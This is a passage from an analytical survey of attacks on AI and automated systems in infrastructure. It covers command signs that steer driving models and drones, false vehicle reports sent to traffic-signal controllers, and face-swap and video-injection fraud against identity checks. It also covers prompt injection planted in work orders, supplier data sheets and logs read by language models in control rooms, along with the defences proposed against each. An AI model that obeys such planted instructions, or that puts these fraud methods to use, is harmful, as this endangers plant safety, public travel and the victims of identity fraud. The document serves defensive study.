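GPT-4o drove better than InternVL2.5 but was also easier to command with signs, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Even with no sign present, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving scenes, so the attack added only 18 percentage points. A model that errs so often would hardly be fit for road use even without an attack.

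GPT-4o's written explanations are the most worrying part. With the sign on the obstacle, the model identified the vehicle ahead and a possible collision, which was enough information to stop, but it took the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. In a simulated flight, a sign also caused a drone to land on a cluttered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof next door.

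The choice of words mattered a great deal. In the driving scenes where the attacker wanted the car to go on, good wording in plain colours worked 66% of the time with GPT-4o, and optimised colours raised this to 84%. In the drone task, colours raised the rate more, from 26% to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the researchers' examples, so bystanders may not understand them.

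Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. No production car was tested. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists similar attacks from the same year. PINA, which injects prompts into navigation agents, has been tested only in simulation, while TRAP, which uses printed patches to hijack a robot's written reasoning, has been tested both in simulation and physically.

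Burbano and colleagues propose using filters to look for injected text in the image or the output and training models to distrust it, but leave both for future work. A driving system can't ignore all text, because temporary signs at roadworks and diversions carry real instructions. A separate brake that acts on measured distance, like the independent switch on a water tank, seems more promising for the robot car, but it would do less against a sign that sends a car down the wrong road.

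### One false report to an optimising signal controller

An attacker can manipulate traffic signals without targeting a camera. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a roadside computer can use these messages to time the lights. I-SIG, one such system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at junctions in Arizona and California. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) examined how a single car broadcasting false data could affect I-SIG.

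I-SIG's planner is an optimiser that engineers wrote to search for the sequence of green lights with the least total delay, so I-SIG is not a learned system. The attack belongs here because, like an attack on a learned controller, it puts false data in a genuine message.

The attacker tampers with the equipment in their own car, which may be parked at a petrol station near the junction, so that the car sends messages with a false position and speed. These messages pass authentication because the car signs them with its real certificate.

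Suppose the last real car on the main road will clear the junction in 15 seconds, and ten cars are waiting on the side road. The attacker reports a fake car that will arrive on the main road in 40 seconds. The planner holds the main road's green until then, so each of the ten waiting drivers loses 25 seconds.

A sensible plan would leave the late car for the next green. I-SIG couldn't do this with its default settings because it planned only one green for each direction and ranked plans first by how few vehicles they left unserved, then by delay. The designers limited the planning because the roadside computer has to finish within about 5 to 7 seconds.

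In simulation, the attack raised delay in 99.9% of 873 traffic snapshots, by as much as 68.1%. If total delay without I-SIG is 100, the system lowers it to 73.4, and the attack can raise that to 123.4 (73.4 × 1.681), which is worse than not using the system. These figures are an upper limit because Chen and colleagues tried all 1,048 possible false reports for each snapshot and kept the most harmful.

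A faster computer could plan further ahead and reduce this weakness. A second weakness will last until 95% of vehicles are connected, which will take 25 to 30 years according to the study. To account for unconnected cars, I-SIG treats the farthest stationary connected car in a lane as the end of a queue and fills the space in front of it with estimated vehicles, one every 6.56 metres. An attacker who falsely reports being stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane can therefore add about 30 nonexistent cars to the estimate with one message.

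The researchers filmed a real junction for an hour and simulated its traffic under attack. Queues for left turns spilled out of their lanes and blocked whole roads, and 22% of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The hardware still enforces minimum and maximum green times, so the false reports cause delay, and nothing in the study suggests they could give conflicting directions a green light at the same time.

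### Signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A learned controller works out by trial and error which light to turn green. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained one in a simulation of a junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds it receives the length of the queue in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle has waited, then picks one of eight safe combinations of green lights. The average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 under a fixed timetable.

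The attacker can add fake vehicles to the queues on one road into the junction. In the main version of the attack, they watch that road and the lights, train a surrogate model to predict the controller's choices, and use it to decide what to report. The surrogate predicted 79% of choices correctly, while a surrogate with data from all four roads reached 99%.

| What the attacker does | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
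|---|---|---|
| Adds random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate that sees one road | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate that sees all roads | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always reports the longest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attacker with no model did at least as well as the others. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full knowledge of the controller's weights gained less than a second over one using the surrogate. False reports can only add vehicles, so the best direction for the attack is obvious in advance and more sophisticated methods can improve little on it. The controller is vulnerable because it trusts the reports, and a hand-written rule that gives green to the longest queue would presumably be vulnerable for the same reason.

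Even the worst of these averages is well below the 38.9 seconds under the fixed timetable. This attack did much less harm than the one in the I-SIG study, which cancelled the system's whole benefit, though the junctions and measures differ. The controller in the table was also one of the more vulnerable. Across five others trained the same way, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

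The attacker saves little time. The wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) describes a more ambitious attack, in which a group of vehicles learns what to report to shorten the group's total travel time.

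Getting the necessary access is harder than the phrase "one attacker" suggests. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that one authenticated car can't by itself pass for 20, so the attacker needs either several false identities or control of the device that reports the queue for that road. An attacker targeting I-SIG needed neither, because the system's own queue estimate added cars that weren't there.

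The most direct defence is to count the cars independently. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicle reports against sensors that the road authority controls. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues explore combining this check with rules that real traffic always obeys. If 30 stationary cars were reported in an empty lane, a roadside sensor would immediately expose the reports as false. Saleh and colleagues suggest a simpler filter based on how fast a queue can physically grow, but have not tested it. An attacker could respond by adding fake vehicles more slowly.

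### Would simpler sabotage do as well?

An attacker targeting stop signs mostly doesn't need adversarial stickers. Someone can remove or cover a sign without knowing anything about neural networks, and this affects drivers as well as cameras. Stickers have one advantage because people still see a stop sign and may leave the altered sign in place for weeks. That helps an attacker only if vehicles miss the sign and nobody inside is watching the road. Evidence from the four commercial cars suggests that success would also depend on the make of car.

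The difference between human drivers and cameras is smaller for false signs, since anyone can put up a convincing fake that will fool both. But a pattern that only a camera takes for a stop sign could make an automated car brake for no reason that the driver behind can see. The car's memory also helps the attacker here.

It is easy to make an automated vehicle stop, for instance by standing in front of it, but hard to make it drive on after it has seen an obstacle. In the robot tests, a command written on a sheet of paper did this. The threat hardly exists unless carmakers let such models decide when to brake, in which case it could grow quickly.

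A false message blocks a junction no more effectively than a broken-down car would, but it is less visible. The sender can sit in a car park while the jam looks like heavy traffic, and can repeat the attack the next day. Chen and colleagues suggest that attackers might have political motives or want to block the way to a competitor's business. But each false message carries the sender's certificate, which gives investigators a lead, and jamming a main road takes one car per junction. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work that found roadside signal equipment with passwords so weak that an intruder could take full control. Where such passwords are still in use, a conventional intrusion would give the attacker more control for less effort.

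## Identity checks: fraud against face recognition in tax and banking services

Some tax offices and banks let people verify their identity by scanning their face with a phone. The user controls the phone and can send false data through it without breaking into a network. Criminals have done this for money since at least 2018, so the evidence includes court cases as well as experiments.

### The Shanghai invoice fraud

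MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit still updates, lists one tax fraud against face recognition as "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System". According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The Star (2021) also carried the story, which comes from the newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

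The face check protected a government platform for issuing tax invoices, which the authorities use to track payments and limit tax evasion. The press accounts and MITRE's entry describe the fraud in similar terms:

1. The criminals bought other people's personal details and high-resolution photographs on an online black market.
2. They used the details to register accounts in the tax system.
3. An app turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths.
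4. When the platform asked to see the user's face, a modified phone sent the video in place of the camera's picture.
5. A shell company issued fake invoices to its clients.

MITRE states that the pair collected $77 million, but the South China Morning Post reports that the invoices were valued at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) and that criminals made "millions of yuan". The difference matters because a fake invoice is worth much less than the amount printed on it. If a company whose profits are taxed at 25% uses a fake invoice for 200,000 yuan to claim an expense it never had, it saves 50,000 yuan, so it would pay the seller less than that. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another database, repeats MITRE's claim almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

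袁 (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reports the Hongkou prosecutors' later account of what is very probably the same case, although they named nobody. The people who got past the face check faced criminal punishment for infringing citizens' personal information. They had used the same method to help others get past checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps, which suggests that they provided a service and the invoice fraud was one use of it.

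In the security conference talk *The Living Dead*, Wang (2023) dates the prosecution to 2020, which would mean the scheme ran for about two years. Wang also mentions two young men who got past a local bank's face check in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts.

Conventional intrusion has produced far more fake invoices. Yicai Global's *Chinese Police Crack Country’s First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* describes a gang that started in 2020 and issued fake invoices worth more than 100 billion yuan, 200 times the Shanghai total. Its ringleader was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

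### Which part of the check failed

US policy classes government services and finance as critical infrastructure, and the Shanghai platform would be included if it were American. The attackers made money by deceiving the machine-learning system that controlled access to the platform, although the system's face-recognition component probably worked correctly.

A face check usually makes two decisions. First, a neural network f converts the new picture x and a reference photo r into lists of numbers. The system treats them as the same person if the lists are close enough:

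‖f(x) − f(r)‖ < τ,

where τ is a threshold. Second, a liveness test decides whether x shows a living person in front of the camera. In Shanghai, x was an animated photograph of the person whose identity the criminals had bought, so a match was the right answer. The liveness test was wrong, and so was the assumption that the picture came from the phone's camera.

AVID classifies the case as an "adversarial example", a term that usually means an input with a specially calculated perturbation. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone calculated one. The method is more like replaying old sensor readings to a water plant's detector, though it still counts as evasion in the broad sense.

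The attackers also needed no knowledge of f, τ or the tax office's computers. They needed to know which movements the check asks for, which an ordinary user can see.

### False faces, false feeds and false documents

In a presentation attack, someone shows a false face to a real camera, while in an injection attack they replace the camera's feed. Presentation attacks can be simple. Fortune (2019) reported that Kneron, a technology company, had used a photo on a phone screen to get past a self-boarding gate at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, and masks to get past payment tablets. Kneron had a commercial interest in such results, but public bodies have since found similar weaknesses. OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) reports that when consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 smart locks, three face-recognition locks opened for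 a photo.

An injection attack bypasses the camera, so it avoids several flaws that can expose a false face shown to a lens. A photo on a screen may show glare, a visible edge or a lack of depth, and a mask does not move like skin. To inject video, however, the attacker has to control the device that sends it, which is easy with their own phone and much harder at an airport gate.

A man in the United States instead got past a face check with his own face. According to MITRE, he obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in wigs. He then sent selfies in the same wigs to ID.me, a company that verifies identities for California's unemployment office. The pictures matched because both showed him, and only the licence was forged, so even a perfect liveness test would not have stopped him. He filed at least 180 claims between October 2020 and December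 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. This gain is better documented than the one in Shanghai because the figure counts money paid out.

Attackers can also target the recognition network itself. In an exercise, MITRE's own team trained a surrogate model on public data and used it to design a printed patch that made a commercial service misidentify a face. The team averaged over many views, as the stop-sign researchers did. A fraudster who can buy a victim's photograph has little reason to make this effort.

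### How liveness tests respond

Passive liveness tests check the picture for signs of a fake, such as screen glare. According to SecurityBrief US, active tests prompt the user to make gestures, then analyse the images and motion for signs of spoofing.

Asking for movements in a random order usually defeats a single fixed recording. Four movements can be ordered in 24 ways, so one recording has a 1 in 24 chance of matching. But an attacker who prepares a separate clip of each movement can play them in whatever order the check asks for. With live face-swapping, the attacker performs the movements while software replaces the face, so more complicated requests add little protection.

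Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes a test by iProov, which sells face checks. Its team used widely available face-swap and virtual-camera software to pass liveness checks and complete identity verification in a test environment. According to MITRE's entry on the exercise, the attack can evade both passive and active liveness checks on mobile devices.

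Even a fairly good liveness test may not stop a patient fraudster. 新华视点's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), an investigation by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that one gang sold forged face videos for 2 to 10 yuan each. If a test catches 95% of such videos and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who tries 20 stolen identities has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. The videos would cost at most 200 yuan. If the test has a flaw that affects all videos of one type, many more will pass.

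MITRE recommends algorithms that detect deepfakes (synthetic images of real people) by looking for odd facial movements, faults in individual pixels or unnatural blinking. Blinking is a weak clue on its own because the Shanghai criminals had software that added it.

The alternative is to check where the picture came from. An app can refuse to run on a modified phone, or the phone's hardware can sign each image so the server can tell it came from the camera. Like authenticating a grid meter's readings, this is weak when the attacker controls the device. SecurityBrief US notes that a virtual camera removes some protections that rely on trusting the hardware. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), Zhang, Ye and colleagues studied apps in which the phone takes the picture and a server verifies it. They found most of these apps vulnerable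 to at least one of four attacks.

A tax office can also limit the damage after a fraudster passes the face check. If a newly registered company could issue only a small value of invoices before an official reviewed the company, the Shanghai group would have needed many more companies to reach 500 million yuan. Such a limit works regardless of the face check's result, though it also slows down honest new companies.

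### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The more recent court cases involve smaller sums. Two of the three cases below come from machine-written summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) and *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). The third comes from Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*.

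| Place and year of report | What the check protected | How people passed it | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, 2025 | Accounts on a financial platform | Face-swapping software | 15,996 yuan stolen from 23 victims' accounts; 4.5 years in prison | OECD |
| Wenzhou, 2025 | Attendance records of local government staff | Printed masks of absent colleagues | False attendance records | OECD |
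| Changsha, 2026 | Payment passwords | AI-generated face videos and authentication codes | 1 year and 10 months in prison; fine of 3,000 yuan | Asia Business Daily |

The man in Nanjing had bought the personal data of 1.95 million people but stole only about 700 yuan on average from each account he entered. The summary does not show how many accounts he tried, so the attack's success rate can't be calculated from these numbers. In Changsha, the offender needed authentication codes as well as a face, so a second check may not help much if the same criminal can obtain both.

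These cases show that the fraud continues and that simple methods sometimes work. They cannot show how common it is, because only offenders whom police catch appear in court.

### Power, water and transport in the incident record

MITRE's July 2026 edition contains 68 case studies. Entries 0 to 40 and 65 to 67 describe 33 exercises by researchers and 11 real incidents. None of these 44 involves an attack on a machine-learning system that helps run a power grid, a water plant or a transport network.

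The 11 incidents also vary in how much they have to do with learned behaviour:

- Three involve identity checks: the Shanghai fraud, the wigs, and ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals that makes false documents and selfie videos.
- Three involve other deceptive data. Phishing sites with altered logos evaded one image model, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and someone flooded a malware-sharing site with misleading samples.
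- The remaining five involve exposed servers, stolen credentials, malicious software packages and similar problems, which could affect systems with no machine learning at all.

Identity checks account for half of the incidents in which somebody fed misleading data to a learned system. They are an obvious target because anyone can send them a picture and a successful attack can lead directly to money.

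A case that appears in several databases may still rest on one original report. MITRE's entries on Tay and ProKYC cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and AVID copied the Shanghai entry.

The closest case in transport is Kneron's test at Schiphol, a company demonstration at a boarding gate that did not affect aircraft movement. Researchers' histories of real incidents at power grids and water utilities likewise include no confirmed case of an attacker deceiving a machine-learning detector.

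### Why the gap in the record is weak evidence

A public database contains only what someone noticed, understood and chose to report. Suppose there had been ten attacks on learned systems in utilities, each with an independent chance p of reaching the public record. The chance that none would appear is (1 − p)¹⁰. If p is 50%, this is about 0.1%, and an empty record would be strong evidence that the ten attacks had not happened. If p is 5%, it is 60%, and an empty record would be unsurprising. Nobody knows p, but there are reasons to think it is low.

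Reporting an attack takes expertise and willingness. MITRE credits the Shanghai entry to a security team at the payments company Ant Group, the wig case to an internal investigation at ID.me, and the phishing case to Norton's research group. A small water utility is unlikely to have a comparable team, and may not want customers to know that someone fooled its alarm.

Fraud is also easier to discover because it leaves traces outside the learned system. 袁 reports that the investigation of the fake invoices led to the people who had got past the face check. In Wenzhou, surveillance cameras filmed the staff in their masks. The phishing researchers could examine logs of their detector's inputs.

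A plant's logs may be much less useful. If an attacker falsifies a sensor's readings before the plant stores them, the database contains the false values and no record of the true ones. An alarm that never sounded leaves no entry to investigate. After an overflow, engineers might reasonably blame a faulty sensor or a badly trained model, and they could not tell either from an attack without an independent measurement.

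However, the gap does not prove that there are hidden attacks. Utilities may run few learned systems that are worth deceiving, and an intruder who can already send commands to a pump may not bother to deceive the detector. Either situation would produce the same empty record as under-reporting. Operators could start to distinguish these explanations by storing readings from a few sensors that the detector does not use, on a system that an intruder in the control network cannot alter. After every missed alarm, they could compare these readings with the ones the detector used.

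## Control rooms: instructions planted in what a language model reads

Much of the text that reaches a control room comes from outside the organisation, such as contractors' requests to take equipment out of service, suppliers' data sheets and customers' emails. When a language model reads this material for the staff, whoever wrote it can plant instructions in it without falsifying any measurements. This is indirect prompt injection, the same weakness that lets people use written signs to give commands to some experimental vehicles.

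### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

Suppose a grid operator's software gives a language model the instruction "Summarise this maintenance request and recommend whether to approve it", followed by a contractor's request. The request includes a sentence telling the reader to recommend approval. A clerk would see that the contractor wrote this sentence and has no authority to give such an order. The model receives the instruction and the request as one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and processes them all in the same way to calculate which token is likely to come next. Because developers train these models to carry out instructions, the most likely continuation may be a recommendation to approve the request, as the contractor wanted.

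The NIST taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix would work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's text separate from the command, so that the database never runs that text as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but David C thinks that nothing may ever stop them completely. He especially distrusts filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

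David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using them. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can call tools, he advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. *AgentSys* (2026), a study of tool-calling agents, points out that an innocent user can set off the attack just by asking the agent to fetch a document, and that attackers can reach many agents by planting text in many places.

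### What is in service and what is on trial

In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. Utilities have since begun to use language models, but the clearest deployed examples handle documents and planning. Pacific Gas and Electric installed a tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to help workers navigate millions of pages of reports and regulations, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The tool's developer, Atomic Canyon, now offers assistants for documents and past operating experience across the US nuclear industry. In World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, the company says this takes AI into "everyday operational use", but its troubleshooting assistant is still in development.

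At Duke Energy, engineers use agents to prepare data and run parts of the studies that determine how new power stations can connect to the grid. The tools these agents call are planning simulators, and T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that engineers make the final decisions. Government offices have gone further, with 82% of 51 US state and territorial chief information officers reporting in a 2025 survey that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

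Most uses closer to the control room are trials. California's grid operator set up a pilot in which a language model reads maintenance requests, looks for anomalies and recommends next steps. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes the model's role as purely advisory. The developers drew on past outages and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes eGridGPT, a research prototype meant to help operators with outage studies and with alarms arriving at 1,000 an hour. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing other tools with Amazon in a research control centre.

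AI agents that can act on the grid directly exist mainly in research papers. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four that can take actions such as changing the output of power stations. Three are described without an explicit check on a command's physical consequences before it is sent, and the fourth relies on a sandbox simulated by a language model. An attacker in 2026 is therefore much more likely to find a model that makes recommendations to a person than one that can open a circuit breaker.

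### An attacker who only has to write

To plant instructions for an AI agent, an attacker only has to place content where the agent will find it, such as in an email, a document or a database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). A supplier, contractor or customer can do this in the normal course of business, without network access or mathematics. By contrast, attacks on a grid's state estimator require knowing the electrical properties of its lines, and the best attacks on a water plant's detector require a copy of the detector.

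Some attackers don't need a business relationship. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a language model that reads security logs and reports to an analyst. Public servers record the traffic they receive, so anyone who contacts one can get some text into its log. The attacker has no password and knows only that a language model will read the log at some point. The attacker wants the model to label the intrusion harmless or leave it out of the summary. The study concerns security monitoring, which utilities also do. An outsider would usually find it harder to influence the text in a plant's own alarm messages.

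The attacker's gain depends on the document. A contractor might want quick approval for an outage, and a supplier might want to hide a defect. Rafy describes a saboteur who alters a work order to instruct an agent to open a heavily loaded line, supposedly to clear a diagnostic code. A July 2025 case described by Help Net Security shows the possible scale of damage, though it involved a programming tool. An update to an Amazon coding assistant contained a prompt with instructions to delete files and shut down servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

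The attacker's main handicap is that they often can't see the model's answer, so they can't tell whether the wording worked. They also leave evidence, because a planted sentence stays in the document, often under the sender's name, whereas a falsified sensor reading replaces the true one in a plant's records. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining the text.

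### Language models in a simulated nuclear control room

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, tested how much harm such messages could do if language models ran a plant. Five agents, all using the same model, play the senior reactor operator, the reactor operator, the turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. They run a simulated nuclear plant described by 14 quantities, including pressures, temperatures and coolant flow. The attacker can't touch the controls and can only send material through four channels:

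- notices, enquiries and work requests from outside
- messages from someone posing as management or maintenance staff
- suppliers' advisories and draft changes to procedures
- the output of a compromised agent that the operators may consult

A session lasts up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker, also a language model, receives a short summary of what happened and can adapt the next message. This feedback is more useful than most real contractors would get.

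An attack counts as successful only when the simulated plant loses one of six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, the heat sink that takes this heat away, the integrity of the coolant circuit, containment, and control of radioactivity. The simulator tracks whether each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the session ends when one is lost. Many other studies instead ask a second language model whether an answer looks harmful, and that judgment is easier to dispute.

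The researchers ran two experiments. In one, the attacker wrote new messages in response to each team. In the other, the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against every model, in the original order and regardless of how the team reacted.

| Model running the plant | Safety function lost, fresh attacks | Safety function lost, replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
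| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 12.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against fresh attacks and slightly better against replayed ones, so these numbers are a poor guide to which model is safer. The fresh attacks are probably closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The replayed set also leaves out sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Almost all successful attacks took three or fewer, so the set may be missing some of the quickest successes.

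Lee and colleagues emphasise that the models rarely failed on the same sessions. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, and all four failed in none. They suggest that a panel of different models, all of which must agree before anything happens, might therefore be much safer. But unrelated random failures would produce a very similar pattern. At the rates in the table, chance alone would give about 55 sessions with at least one failure (149 × [1 − 0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879]) and almost certainly none with four. Each model played each session only once, and might fail on different sessions if it played them again. A panel could still help, but an attacker who knew about it would write messages to persuade all its members.

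With ten optional safeguards switched on, the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the most protected setting, which combined the safeguards with the safety adviser in a plant running normally throughout, attackers succeeded in 1 of 72 sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 31 of 72 against Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator who tests safeguards with one model and later switches to another would have to test them again.

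These percentages don't estimate the risk at a real reactor. The simulator does not reproduce reactor physics in detail, the researchers used a single random seed for each model, and all four models are relatively small. In half of the fresh attacks, the plant developed a small coolant leak during the run, and the published tables don't show how often the same teams would have lost a safety function without an attacker. A program with fixed rules stood in for the human who approves important actions.

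### False facts in industrial documents

For now, a supplier's data sheet is a more realistic route for planted instructions. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted text in invented industrial documents and asked five language models to turn them into standard records. The six tasks covered product data, chemical hazards, maintenance work orders, suppliers' quotes, quality inspections and customs forms. The planted text was somewhere in the source document in half of the trials and at the end of the prompt in the other half. A program then searched each record for signs that the attack had worked.

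It had worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 57.0% of those with the text in the source document, which is the version a supplier could carry out. These averages depend heavily on the choice of models. The three small open models failed 84–90% of the time, GPT-4o 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 10.7%. (The paper gives the Claude version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.)

False facts were the planted text most likely to end up in the record, appearing there in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the task, with the highest rate for maintenance work orders. GPT-4o accepted them every time and Claude Sonnet 45% of the time, although Claude Sonnet never followed text that openly told it to abandon its instructions. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles the ordinary corrections users make. The model also has nothing to check it against. A good model may catch more blatant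 planted text. In one supplier's quote, Claude Sonnet kept the true total of $11,040 and noted that the document had tried to change the price to one cent. In another case, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but printed the number in the warning.

A supplier could also put a false value in the data sheet, and a clerk might copy it too. Planted text gives the supplier an advantage if people who look at the sheet see the correct value while the model reads something else. The study doesn't test this, because it used plain text files in which a reader could find the planted sentence, and nobody reviewed the finished records. The percentages therefore describe how often false content gets past the model, and an organisation with good checks might stop much of it. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which would work here for the same reason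 that a second supplier of temperatures helps a demand forecaster.

### Checking the command instead of the text

David C recommends putting most of the effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model has read. He cites the rule that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads a contractor's request could then do only what the contractor could do. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks refrain from using their tools when the only authorisation comes from an untrusted ticket, log or set of instructions.

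Power grids allow another kind of limit, because a computer can calculate what a command would do. In Rafy's design, the agent can only propose an action. A separate program tests it on a model of the grid and releases it only if no line becomes overloaded, no area loses its connection, and generators and customer disconnections stay within set limits.

In the state-estimation example, two parallel lines each carry 10 megawatts. If each can safely carry 15 and planted text leads the agent to propose opening one of them, the command is well formed. However the attacker worded the text, the program rejects the command because it calculates that the other line would have to carry 20 megawatts.

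Rafy tested this on a simulated grid with 14 buses. A random generator replaced the language model and proposed unsafe actions with a preset probability of 84%, so the test doesn't measure how often planted text would mislead a real model. A filter for suspicious phrases let through 210 of the 421 unsafe proposals, and the physical check let through none. That result was almost guaranteed, because the check used the same calculation that had determined which proposals were unsafe. When the true loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than the limits in the program, it accepted 30.1%.

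An attacker could create such errors on purpose. If consistent false data made each line appear to carry 7 megawatts, the program would calculate 14 on the remaining line and release a command that actually put 20 on it. But the attacker would need access to the meters, which an attack using only planted text does not require. The check also accepts harmful commands that break no physical limit, such as one that runs an expensive power station to benefit its owner.

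### When a person has to approve

As of 2026, operators largely keep language models in the business network and have a person approve each action. CISA's guide places language models mostly at the business levels, and both the California pilot and Duke Energy leave decisions to people. Under this arrangement, a contractor's planted sentence can't switch anything off unless somebody acts on it.

Keeping the model in the office protects the plant less than it seems to, because people act on the model's output. Maintenance crews follow work orders, and a recommendation about an outage can change which lines are in service the next day. *Poisoning the Watchtower* assumes a model with no tools and still expects that a false summary could mislead an analyst or delay the response to an intrusion.

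How much human approval helps depends on what the reviewer reads. Suppose planted text produces a bad recommendation in 10% of attempts, and a reviewer who reads the original request rejects 90% of those recommendations, so 1% of attempts succeed. If the reviewer reads only the model's summary, which the planted text has also shaped, most of the 10% may get through. Operators want these tools because they don't have time to read everything. At 1,000 alarms an hour, a new one arrives every 3.6 seconds, so nobody can check the original behind each line of a summary.

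People may also come to accept a machine's advice without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions can create it, and a New York audit of utilities' use of AI identified a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Neither reports how often control-room staff approve bad advice, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Watson and colleagues had no human reviewers. There is still good reason to worry, because if a tool is right 999 times out of 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right and finishes sooner. Daily experience therefore does little to discourage the habit.

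Asking people to approve every action could make this worse by giving them more to review. Rafy's design reduces the number of requests by sending a person only the commands that fail the physical check. But a command that passes, such as starting the expensive power station, gets no human review.

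## Official guidance and law on attacks against AI in infrastructure

Governments also recommend keeping a person between a model and the plant. CISA and its partners did so in a voluntary joint guide published in December 2025, along with recommending measures on data, vendors, testing and fallback. The EU has a binding law that names data poisoning and evasion, but its duties for infrastructure start only in December 2027 and do not cover several kinds of system that researchers have attacked.

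### The four principles of the joint guide

CISA arranges its advice under four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how these systems fail and train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Before buying an AI system, they should ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should also protect the data it uses and question the vendor.
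3. **Establish governance and assurance frameworks.** Somebody must be responsible for each system, and operators should test it before it reaches a live plant.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** People should take part in critical decisions, and the plant should keep running safely when the AI fails.

On language models the guide is blunt: they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

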